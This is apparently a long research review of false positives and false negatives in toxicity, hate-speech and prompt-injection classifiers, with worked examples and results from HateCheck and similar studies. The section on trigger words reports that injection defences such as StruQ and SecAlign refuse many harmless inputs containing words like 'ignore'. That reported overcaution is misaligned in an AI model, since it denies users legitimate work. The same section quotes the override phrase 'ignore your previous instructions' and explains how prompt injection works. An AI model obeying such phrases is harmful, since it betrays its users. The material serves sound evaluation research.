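*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, gives an example of implicit abuse: "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. OLMo-2-7B raises few false alarms, possibly because it reacts only to explicit language. In the same benchmark, four dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms than general models, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average. But the dedicated models could miss more harmful texts when the harm was of a kind they weren't designed for.

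Sarcasm and polite contempt work similarly. "How brave of you to share that with everyone" may be sincere or cruel, and often only the preceding post shows which.

Some false negatives occur because the classifier does not recognise the concept at all. In the otome posts, Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier missed abbreviated profanity such as "tmd", words replaced with sound-alikes, and insults that only players would understand. Changing the weight on insults would not fix these errors. Of the distinct toxic expressions that their model did find on Weibo, 39.89% used slang, abbreviations or substitutions. The share among those it missed could well be higher.

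### Error counts from 2026

The table compares classifiers from three studies. "Wrong flags" is the share of flagged texts that the annotators considered harmless.

| Classifier and texts | Toxic texts missed | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, news comments | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Weibo posts about games | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, Reddit posts about games | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Reddit posts about AI | 21% | 27% |

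The first row is from Dhara and Sheth (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* trained RoBERTa on 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. The model correctly flagged 196 of the 316 toxic comments (62%), missed the other 120, and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 94%, but a classifier that never flags anything would reach 92% on the same comments.

The model flagged 3.2% of the harmless comments as toxic (118 false positives) and missed 38% of the toxic ones (120 false negatives). Dhara and Sheth take the similar counts as a sign that the model leans neither way, but its error rate is much higher on toxic comments. They also describe "lexical over-attribution" in the false positives and indirect toxicity in the false negatives. They looked at selected cases and did not count how many errors were of each kind, so their study shows that over-attribution may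 occur but not how often.

Two long-time players labelled 4,308 otome posts. The study also shows that adjusting the threshold can do little to fix the errors. Zhang and colleagues chose the Perspective thresholds that gave the best balance of errors on these same posts (0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit). Perspective still missed 42% of the toxic posts on Weibo, where 63% of its flags were wrong, and 61% on Reddit, where 75% were wrong.

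When the researchers later read 100 flagged posts from each platform, they judged only 2% on Weibo and 4% on Reddit to be harmless, compared with 16% and 22% in the table. The second reading had a category for "aggressive disagreement" that included strong negativity towards companies and characters, so it probably covered posts that the original rules would have counted as harmless criticism. The researchers also relabelled posts from 200 threads with the whole conversation in view, and the labels hardly changed (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Labelling posts without their thread therefore seems to cause few errors in these communities.

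Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, give the most detailed breakdown. Yage Zhang is the first author of both this study and the one on otome games. Three annotators labelled 766 Reddit posts about AI, and GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, classified them by the same rules. It missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts:

- 10 used sarcasm or mild derision.
- 9 expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often with the word "slop".
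- 3 quoted AI-generated text or vented without a clear target.
- 2 contained a label such as "AI bro" in an otherwise neutral text.

It also flagged 32 of the 654 harmless posts:

- 13 criticised AI products or companies with profanity or strong words.
- 9 disagreed with the other side without insults.
- 7 were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks about the author.
- 3 reported harassment.

Over-weighting would explain the 13 false positives with strong words, especially since the prompt told the model to treat strong criticism as harmless by default. The nine without insults need another explanation. Reliance on explicit insults would also fit the missed sarcastic posts, but the model gave too little weight to "slop" and "AI bro", which are explicit.

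The annotation rules also affect what counts as an error. The study of AI communities and the otome study both use Perspective's definition of toxicity. In the AI study, a post calling an AI-generated clip "revolting garbage" is an example of toxicity, but in the otome study, calling a promotion garbage counts as harmless. A classifier that tolerates harsh words about things would do well on the otome posts and miss toxic posts about AI.

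The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the community. About half of the 766 posts came from communities that support, oppose or debate AI. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9% of the harmless posts there, and 25 of its 108 flags were wrong. In general communities, such as the one for ChatGPT, it flagged only 1.9% of harmless posts, but 7 of its 12 flags were wrong because toxic posts were rare there.

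Other language models given the same instructions made quite different errors. GPT-5-mini missed only 2% of the toxic posts, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4-mini, but half of its flags were wrong. That difference looks like a change of threshold. GLM-4-32B missed 62% of the toxic posts with the same share of wrong flags as GPT-5.4-mini, so its difference doesn't look like a change of threshold.

### Language models as moderators

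In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined how much offensive words explain language models' false positives. They took comments that human annotators considered harmless and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by whether they contained an insult, a slur or profanity. Then they asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models, whether each comment was toxic.

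On 30,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments, all eleven models flagged comments with offensive terms more often than comments without them. Larger models generally had fewer false positives than smaller ones from the same group. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on two other datasets, IsHate and SBIC. The table gives the results for a simple yes-or-no prompt.

| Dataset | Harmless comments flagged, with offensive terms | Harmless comments flagged, without | Share of false positives without offensive terms |
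|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% (3,122 of 4,264) | 7.9% (1,080 of 13,605) | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% (2,315 of 6,462) | 7.2% (1,686 of 23,457) | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% (674 of 1,381) | 5.6% (1,589 of 28,619) | 70% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the last column as roughly half and correctly conclude that offensive words don't fully account for the errors. But the share is a poor measure of the weight on offensive words. It is highest for Civil Comments because 95% of the harmless comments there have no offensive terms, so even a low error rate on those comments produces many false positives. The share also depends on the cut-off. When GPT-4o rated comments from 1 to 5, the share was 52% with a cut-off of 4 or more and 81% with 3 or more.

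The gap between the two rates is better evidence of reliance on offensive words, but it doesn't prove too much reliance without a baseline, such as the single human rater Yue and Vance used. The 73% for IsHate is also doubtful because IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, while the prompt asked about toxicity. A model that calls "You're an idiot" toxic has arguably answered correctly, even though the sentence is not hate speech.

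To explain the other false positives, Wang and colleagues first asked the models why a comment was toxic. The answers were generic. For "Can you read?", GPT's answer was that the commenter probably meant to belittle someone. They then tried an indirect method, which they call topic association analysis, on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Collect harmless comments of fewer than ten words, without offensive terms, that the model flags.
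2. Ask the same model who probably wrote each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo produced a participant in a heated online debate.
3. Extract the common topics from these scenarios. This gave 17 topics, to which the researchers added eight on race, gender and politics.
4. Use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to measure whether each topic is closer to the scenario or to the original comment.

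The index for a topic is the share of comments for which the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is, minus the share for which the comment is closer. The researchers calculate it for false positives and again for harmless comments that the model correctly passed. They subtract the second index from the first to get the topic's association with false positives. For example, if the scenario is closer to politics for 80% of the false positives and 60% of the correctly passed comments, and the comment is closer for the rest, the indices are 0.6 and 0.2, and the difference is 0.4.

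Debate, conspiracy and politics had strong positive differences in all three models. The differences for racial topics were near zero, and the difference for education was negative. GPT-4 Turbo had a stronger association with politics than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it had fewer false positives overall.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the positive differences are partly to be expected, because the 17 topics came from the scenarios for false positives. The prompt for the scenarios included an example about a politician, which may have made politics more prominent, but it cannot explain the whole difference because the prompt was the same for both groups of comments. A scenario that a model writes after making a decision may not have played any part in that decision.

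The researchers therefore changed the context directly in an experiment. They put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", in front of 5,000 harmless comments and compared the results with those for a neutral introduction, "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". The table shows the share of comments flagged.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
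|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |

For GPT-3.5, attributing the comments to a Republican more than doubled the false positives, from 49 to 107. For GPT-4, attributing them to a politician raised the false positives from 30 to 43, and attributing them to a Democrat made no difference. The comments stayed the same, so the introductions must have caused the changes, though they changed the speaker as well as the topic.

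The effects are small, and their sizes don't match the topic analysis. GPT-3.5 had the weakest associations in that analysis but responded most to politics in this experiment, both in percentage points and relative to its neutral rate. The experiment shows that context can change a decision, but it can hardly account for most of the false positives without offensive terms. Yue and Vance's finding about "you" may explain them better. "Can you read?" and "Silence would suit you better" both address someone directly, as does "Yes you are", which GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged.

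### Trigger words in other classifiers

The same kind of error occurs in software that detects prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping that a language model will follow them. These attacks often contain words like "ignore" or "override", as in "ignore your previous instructions". Such words are evidence of an attack, just as insults are evidence of abuse, but detectors can give them too much weight.

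*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defences that train a language model to resist injections. StruQ refused 70–71% of harmless samples with trigger words, including an explanation of how to ignore whitespace in git diff, which compares versions of code. SecAlign refused only 3.3–6.7% of such samples in general text, but 45–65% when they also contained security terms, even though its training had included harmless security documents to prevent such refusals. The test used 61 harmless samples in total, so the percentages are rough.

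*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three trigger words. The false positive rate of Granite, a safety classifier, rose from 1.77% (2 prompts) with one trigger word to 10.62% (12 prompts) with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but this doesn't show that it works well, because a classifier that ignores prompt injections altogether would get the same result. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds that NotInject may underestimate the problem, because its prompts are ordinary text with trigger words inserted rather than security-related writing, where such words occur naturally.

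A detector that rarely flags harmless ordinary text can still often flag other harmless text. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. But it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs from AI agents' software tools in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. One task can involve several outputs, so in the first benchmark these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The outputs contained no instructions, so the trigger may be something other than the typical words of an attack.

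*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single trigger word into harmless inputs raised refusals by 40–50%. Comparable words that are not typical of attacks had no such effect. Because the rest of the input stayed the same, the trigger word must have caused the extra refusals.

### Why an error count doesn't reveal the cause

The error counts for toxicity lack this kind of control, so a classifier may have flagged a harmless comment containing an insult for some other reason. GPT-4o flagged 5.6% of the harmless news comments without offensive terms. At that rate, it would have flagged about 77 of the 1,381 harmless comments with offensive terms, but it flagged 674. The roughly 600 extra flags may be due to the offensive terms, but also to whatever tends to accompany them, such as anger, politics or the word "you".

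An insult can cause a false positive even when its weight is correct. In the worked example, a comment with an insult and contextual evidence of +1.0 scores 0.73 with the correct weights. Without the insult it would score 0.23, so the insult takes it over the threshold of 0.5. But 27% of such comments are harmless, and a classifier with the correct weights would still flag them.

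## Testing with labelled examples that contain the concept

The simplest test for over-weighting is to split labelled texts into those with the concept and those without it, and compare the classifier's error rates in the two groups. This requires only the labels and the classifier's output. Equal error rates are a sensible goal for an irrelevant concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, but not for a relevant one, such as an insult.

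### Why a sound classifier has unequal error rates

Suppose that among the 10,000 comments from the worked example, 80% of the abusive ones and 20% of the harmless ones appear in a hostile context, whether or not they contain an insult. The table gives the scores of two classifiers that both use the context correctly. One has the correct weight for insults (2.20) and the other has the weight from the skewed training set (5.60).

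| Comments | Truly abusive | Score, correct weight | Score, excess weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, hostile context | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Insult, mild context | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| No insult, hostile context | 720 of 2,340 (31%) | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| No insult, mild context | 180 of 6,660 (3%) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier with the correct weight flags only the first group. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20% for comments with an insult, but 0% and 100% for comments without one. Bias@C, the sum of the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates, is 100 points. Yet no classifier with the same information could make fewer than this classifier's 1,100 errors.

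A classifier that ignored insults and flagged every comment with a hostile context would pass the test, because all its error rates would be 20%, but it would make 2,000 errors. A team that required equal error rates would therefore choose the worse classifier.

Real classifiers also recognise explicit abuse more often than implicit abuse. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four hate speech classifiers on short sentences with known labels. Perspective recognised 96–99% of explicit attacks, such as "[group] are scum", but only 85% of implicit ones, such as "[group] belong in a zoo". The gap was wider for two BERT models. The fourth classifier, SiftNinja, recognised hardly any attacks of either kind.

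### Comparing the predicted share with the true share

A fairer test takes the texts that contain the concept and compares the share that the classifier predicts to be in the target class with the true share. If the scores are meant as probabilities, the predicted share is their average. In the example, half of the comments with an insult are abusive. The classifier with the correct weight gives these comments an average score of 0.50, while the one with the excess weight gives them an average of 0.84, which is 34 percentage points too high.

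The team should also compare the average score with the share of abusive texts among those without the concept. The classifier with the excess weight gives these texts an average score of 0.04, while 10% of them are abusive, so its scores are too high only for texts with insults. If its scores were 34 points too high in both groups, the classifier would be overscoring texts in general, and changing the weight on insults would not help.

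The comparison has to be made separately within each kind of context, such as quotations, jokes between friends and arguments between strangers, because errors in different contexts can cancel out overall. A classifier that ignored the context and gave every comment with an insult a score of 0.50 would match the overall share exactly, but it would be 30 points too low in hostile contexts and 30 points too high in mild ones.

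Some language models return only "yes" or "no", so the predicted share has to be the share of texts they flag, which is less reliable. The classifier with the correct weight flags none of the comments without an insult, although 10% of them are abusive, because none reaches the threshold.

Estimating the true share requires a random sample of texts that contain the concept. Labelling 400 of them gives a share near 50% to within about 5 percentage points, and labelling 100 gives it to within about 10. Each kind of context needs its own sample, which can require much more labelling. Harmless quotations of a slur, for example, may be so rare that a random sample contains only two or three.

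### Challenge sets and HateCheck

A challenge set avoids the problem of rare cases because researchers write or select the texts themselves. All of its texts contain the concept, but only some belong to the target class. A classifier that relies on the concept alone can't separate the two groups.

The sentences Röttger and colleagues wrote include several such sets. They define hate speech, their target class, as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful statements to criticise them.

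The resulting 29 tests contain 3,728 sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them. The researchers made most sentences from templates by filling a gap with the name of each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template.

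Test F2 has 140 hateful sentences such as "[group] are disgusting". Test F21 has 141 harmless sentences that denounce such statements, for example "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Other tests pair hateful profanity with harmless profanity, and slurs used as attacks with reclaimed slurs. The table gives the share of sentences that each classifier flagged as hateful. The two BERT models were trained on different datasets, one of about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other of about 100,000.

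| Sentences | BERT (25,000) | BERT (100,000) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group called disgusting (F2, hateful) | 88.6% | 84.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Objection to this (F21, harmless) | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
| Slur as an attack (F7, hateful) | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur (F9, harmless) | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Profanity against a group (F10, hateful) | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
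| Other profanity (F11, harmless) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The first three classifiers flagged most of the objections to hate, only 14 to 18 percentage points less often than the hate itself. None of the four did better than guessing at telling reclaimed slurs from attacks. Three flagged the reclaimed uses clearly more often than the attacks, and the first BERT model flagged both about equally often. Results varied greatly by word. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets flagged none of the reclaimed uses of "bitch" but all of the reclaimed uses of three slurs against gay people, though there are only 15 or 16 sentences for each of these words.

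The last two rows only partly support Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that the two BERT models and Perspective can distinguish between different uses of profanity. The hateful sentences name a protected group, while the harmless ones, such as "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here", do not. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of [group]", so it could do well on the profanity tests just by reacting to the names of groups. This explanation is less likely for Perspective, which flagged only 16% of the neutral sentences.

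A result for one target class is weak evidence about another, even when both come from the same service. Surge AI found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to 61% of harmless comments with profanity. The 2% from Röttger and colleagues is based on Perspective's score for attacks on someone's identity, which profanity alone should hardly affect.

### Newer versions and newer models

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues adapt them to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with local experts choosing the groups and slurs. They report that current models have trouble with slang and with sentences that object to hate. Neither version tests reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so both omit a pair of tests that all four of the original classifiers failed.

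*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small open language models on the English HateCheck sentences. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall score but misclassified 93.75% of one kind of objection to hate speech, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

The researchers also tried adding exceptions to the definition of hate speech in the prompt. For Mistral, another of the three models, this reduced errors on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%, but its overall score on HateCheck fell, so it must have done worse on other sentences. This looks more like a general drop in flagging than better use of context.

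The newest models do much better. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tests GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, along with cheaper models that choose between fixed answers. It reports macro-F1, which combines missed texts and wrong flags into one score for each class, then averages the two classes' scores. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | HateCheck | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | HateXplain posts |
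|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.682 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| Jev (fixed answers) | 0.960 | 0.691 | 0.738 |

The best models now do too well on HateCheck for their overall scores to distinguish them, but a model with a high overall score can still have a serious weakness in one test. For example, a model that recognised every hateful sentence and wrongly flagged 75 of the 1,165 harmless ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.976. If all 75 were in F21, the model would be flagging more than half of the objections to hate, and only the results for each test would show this.

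The lower scores on real posts have several possible causes. Real posts are messier, and their labels are more often disputed. The definition in the prompt may also differ from the one the annotators had in mind. For HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow a definition from another dataset.

The models may also have seen HateCheck during training, since its sentences have been public for years. Melis and colleagues suspect that this happened with Llama 3, which scored higher on HateCheck without a definition of hate speech (84.8) than with the best of their definitions (80.1). Röttger and colleagues themselves say that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

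### One number for all thresholds

The results so far depend on where each classifier's threshold lies. Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to compare classifiers without choosing one. They take a challenge set with equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts, calculate the classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, and plot accuracy against the threshold. Their measure of false global sufficiency is the area above this curve:

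False_Suff = 1 − area under the accuracy curve

There is a simpler way to get the same number. An abusive text with a score of s counts as correct at every threshold below s, so it adds s to the area. A harmless text with a score of s counts as correct at every threshold above s, so it adds 1 − s. Averaged over the whole set, half of which is abusive, this gives:

- Area = ½ × (average score of abusive texts) + ½ × (1 − average score of harmless texts)
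- Area = ½ × (1 + gap), where the gap is the first average minus the second
- False_Suff = ½ × (1 − gap)

So False_Suff depends only on the gap between the two classes' average scores. A value of 0 means that every abusive text scores 1 and every harmless text scores 0. A value of 0.40 means a gap of 0.20, and 0.50 means no gap. Above 0.50, the harmless texts have the higher average score.

The measure alone can't distinguish a classifier that overreacts to the concept from one that doesn't react to it at all. A classifier that gives every text a score of 1 has no gap between the classes and gets 0.50, as intended, but one that gives every text a score of 0 also gets 0.50. On F2 and F21, Perspective flags nearly every text and SiftNinja hardly any. Yet if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, Perspective gets 0.43 and SiftNinja 0.60, both near 0.50. Anyone using the measure therefore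 also has to check that the scores are high for both classes.

False_Suff also penalises a classifier whose scores for abusive and harmless texts are close together. If a classifier gave every abusive text 0.60 and every harmless text 0.55, a threshold between the two would classify every text correctly, yet False_Suff would be 0.475. Nejadgholi and colleagues would consider this fair, because they want a classifier that works over a wide range of thresholds. But moving the two scores further apart would lower False_Suff without changing what the classifier has learned about the concept.

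Even a classifier that gives the concept the correct weight can have a False_Suff above zero. For the comments with an insult in the table at the start of this section, the classifier with the correct weight has a gap of 0.36 and a False_Suff of 0.32. The classifier with the excess weight has a False_Suff of 0.42. The 0.32 comes entirely from the difficulty of the comments, and only the extra 0.10 comes from over-weighting. With real texts, nobody knows what False_Suff the best possible classifier would have, which is a good reason to use the measure only to compare classifiers on the same texts.

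### Results for three classifiers

Nejadgholi and colleagues compared three public classifiers, all based on RoBERTa, and named them after their training data:

- **Jigsaw** predicts toxicity. Its training data were 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and the 1.8 million news comments in Civil Comments.
- **Civil Comments** predicts toxicity and six subtypes, and its training data were the news comments alone. Its developers also trained it to treat comments about different identity groups fairly.
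- **TweetEval** predicts whether a tweet is offensive. The model first learned from 58 million unlabelled tweets and then from about 12,000 labelled ones.

The first concept tested was the description of a protected group with negative-emotion words, using 140 sentences each from F2 and F21. The values were 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval, which correspond to gaps between the average scores of 0.20, 0.18 and zero. TweetEval gave sentences that attack a group about the same scores as sentences that defend it. All three classifiers gave high scores to both classes, flagging most of the sentences over a wide range of thresholds, so the values indicate too much reliance on the concept.

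The researchers then wrote their own sentences about groups that HateCheck doesn't cover, such as doctors, football players and "my neighbours". For each of four emotions, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled each one in with eight groups, which gave 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences per emotion. The emotion words came from a published lexicon. The table gives False_Suff for each emotion.

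| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Civil Comments | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

TweetEval again has the highest values, though for anger it is nearly the same as Civil Comments. The difference is largest for disgust, where Jigsaw's average scores are 0.84 apart and TweetEval's only 0.28. But TweetEval reaches high accuracy on the disgust sentences within a narrow range of thresholds. It must therefore distinguish many of the abusive sentences from the harmless ones, and part of its poor result comes from scores that are close together. Using concept activation vectors, which measure a concept's influence inside the model, the same researchers also found the strongest influence in TweetEval.

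Jigsaw's drop from 0.40 to 0.08 looks like evidence that it handles disgust well when no protected group is involved. But the two sets differ in another way. F2 and F21 use the same words, so "disgusting" appears in both the attack and the objection to it, and only the context separates them. In the newer set, the published examples use different words for the two classes:

| Emotion | Word in the abusive example | Word in the harmless example |
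|---|---|---|
| Disgust | trash | vindictive |
| Anger | abhorrent | infuriated |
| Sadness | pathetic | crushed |
| Fear | scary | threatened |

"Trash" is an insult and "vindictive" is, at most, a criticism, so a classifier could separate these sentences by those words alone. The low values for disgust may therefore show only that Jigsaw can detect insulting words. The result for protected groups is better evidence of over-weighting, because a classifier can't do well on that test from the words alone.

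### What written sentences can't show

The sets also contain few independent examples. The 40 abusive sentences about disgust come from five templates, and a classifier will probably give similar scores to "Doctors are known for being trash" and "Teachers are known for being trash". If the scores for one harmless template changed from 0 to 1, the average for harmless sentences would rise by 0.20 and False_Suff by 0.10. That is as large as the difference between Jigsaw and TweetEval on protected groups, although one template has less effect there because F2 and F21 have about four times as many. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful in either set.

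More sentences take more work to check. HateCheck needed ten trained annotators and nearly 20,000 judgments. For *SEAHateCheck*, 12 native speakers checked 16,415 sentences, with three people reading each one, and Ng and colleagues kept 13,579. To get more sentences with less work, they had a language model write another 19,802 and checked a sample of 400. The generated sentences were also longer and more colloquial, but almost all of their labels depend on the model having written what the prompt asked for.

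Sentences written for a test are also short and clear. Those in HateCheck average under nine words, and the set leaves out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. Its annotators agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). This makes a classifier's errors easy to identify, but it also means the set contains none of the cases people argue about. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest future challenge sets should use real posts.

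Chance and colleagues collected such a set of 300 posts with slurs, but the community members who labelled them hardly agreed, so the true share of derogatory posts is uncertain. The researchers drew the posts from about 12,000 tweets and several existing datasets, choosing ones that an automatic classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. Because this selection wasn't random and left out posts with middling scores, the share of derogatory posts in the set may not match the share on any platform.

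Chance and Chang used the majority label for each post, which classed about 59% of the uses as reclaimed and 41% as derogatory. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged all of the reclaimed uses and nearly all of the derogatory ones. It therefore flagged close to 100% of the uses when only about 41% were derogatory, which is almost complete false global sufficiency.

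Slurs may still not be the reason WildGuard flags these tweets. Its developers built it to check requests to language models, not tweets, so it might flag most tweets of this kind even without slurs. Every tweet in the set contains a slur, so the set can't show whether this is happening. Testing a few hundred similar tweets without slurs would show it. Any challenge set needs such a comparison group to show more than a high rate of flagging.

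Results for ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores a text against a written policy, show why the choice of measure matters. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in their study. But the average score it gave to posts fell for both kinds, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The gap between the two averages grew by only 0.07, which on a balanced set would lower False_Suff by about 0.035. Most of the improvement came from lower scores for both kinds of post, so a higher threshold might have achieved much the same without a new policy.

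## Testing by editing the text

The texts in a challenge set differ in many ways, so it is often unclear which difference the classifier responded to. Researchers can avoid this by changing one part of a single text and comparing the scores before and after. Wang and colleagues made simple edits of this kind when they put introductions in front of harmless comments.

### One sentence, edited both ways

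The worked example includes a harmless complaint, "He called the referee an idiot, which was out of line." The classifier with the excess weight gives it log-odds of 0.80, or a score of 0.69, and flags it.

Suppose we replace only the insult, so that the text reads "He called the referee by his first name, which was out of line." The classifier's log-odds fall by 5.60, which is the learned concept weight, and its score falls from 0.69 to 0.01. With the correct weights, the log-odds would fall by only 2.20, and the score would fall from 0.18 to 0.02.

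Suppose we keep the insult and change everything else, as in "I felt like an idiot when I saw my umbrella at home." If this context adds −2.0 to the classifier's log-odds, the total is 0.30 and the score is 0.57, so the classifier still flags the sentence. The correct score is 0.12.

If replacing the concept removes the flag, the concept was necessary for the flag. This alone is not a fault, because a comment that is offensive only because it contains an insult should lose its flag when the insult is removed. If the flag stays when everything except the concept is changed, the concept is close to sufficient for the flag, which is a fault whenever the new texts are harmless.

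### Necessity and sufficiency scores

A single edit proves little, because the result may depend on the replacement. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore edit each sentence many times and calculate two scores for every word. Let f be the classifier and c a random text similar to the original. For a word w in a sentence that f labels hateful:

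- Necessity = P(f(c with w replaced) = harmless | c contains w and f(c) = hateful)
- Sufficiency = P(f(c with w put in) = hateful | c lacks w and f(c) = harmless)

For a perfect hate speech classifier, the word "women" in "I hate women" would have low sufficiency, because naming a group is not hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech.

The researchers estimate the scores in four steps:

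1. Blank out a random selection of words. For necessity, the selection includes w. For sufficiency, it leaves w in place.
2. Have a language model fill each blank with a short phrase.
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence.
4. Average the results over about 100 new sentences for each word and score.

The second step uses the language model GPT-2, which the researchers trained further on 130,430 harmless posts and comments. A model trained on all kinds of posts might complete a sentence about women with something hateful, which the classifier would be right to flag.

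The average gives more weight to sentences that isolate the word. If the language model replaces k of a sentence's n words, the result gets a weight of 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency. Suppose three edits of "I hate women" replace "women":

- "I hate surprises" (one word replaced, weight 1): no longer flagged
- "I hate crying" (one word replaced, weight 1): still flagged
- "I miss the summer" (two words replaced, weight ½): no longer flagged

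The necessity of "women" is then (1 + 0 + ½) ÷ 2½ = 0.6. For sufficiency, suppose the classifier flags "I admire women" (one word replaced, weight ½) but not "There were two women" (two words replaced, weight 1). The weighted average is ½ ÷ 1½ = 0.33, and the researchers subtract a baseline prediction from it. These averages only approximate the definitions, because the researchers skip the conditions on f(c) to save computing time.

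### Six classifiers and two groups

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on two datasets from Twitter and one from Reddit. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general. They calculated the scores for "women" and "Muslims" in 120 explicitly hateful sentences from HateCheck, leaving out any that a classifier had missed. They then ran each classifier on 45 neutral or positive sentences about each group, such as "I love [group]", and measured how often it flagged them.

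| Training data and labels | Sufficiency, "women" | Harmless sentences flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (62,000 posts), hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Twitter (62,000 posts), abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Twitter (20,000 posts), hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Twitter (20,000 posts), abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
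| Reddit (14,000 posts), hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit (14,000 posts), abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

In five of the six classifiers, "Muslims" was nearly sufficient for a flag, and these five flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, the correlation between sufficiency and the share of harmless sentences flagged is about 0.95. Sufficiency is less useful for comparing classifiers with similar scores. Three classifiers that scored between 0.21 and 0.34 for "women" had the same error rate.

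For the first classifier in the table, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much" but only 0.20 in the same sentence about Muslims. The classifier usually still flagged the sentence about Muslims when "disgust" was gone.

The abuse classifier trained on the larger Twitter dataset had the lowest average necessity for the two groups (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"), and it made a different kind of error. It flagged 37% of sentences that abuse objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", the highest rate of the six classifiers. It also flagged 72% of sentences that abuse individuals, such as "You make me sick". HateCheck labels abuse of individuals as non-hateful, but a classifier trained to detect abuse should probably flag it.

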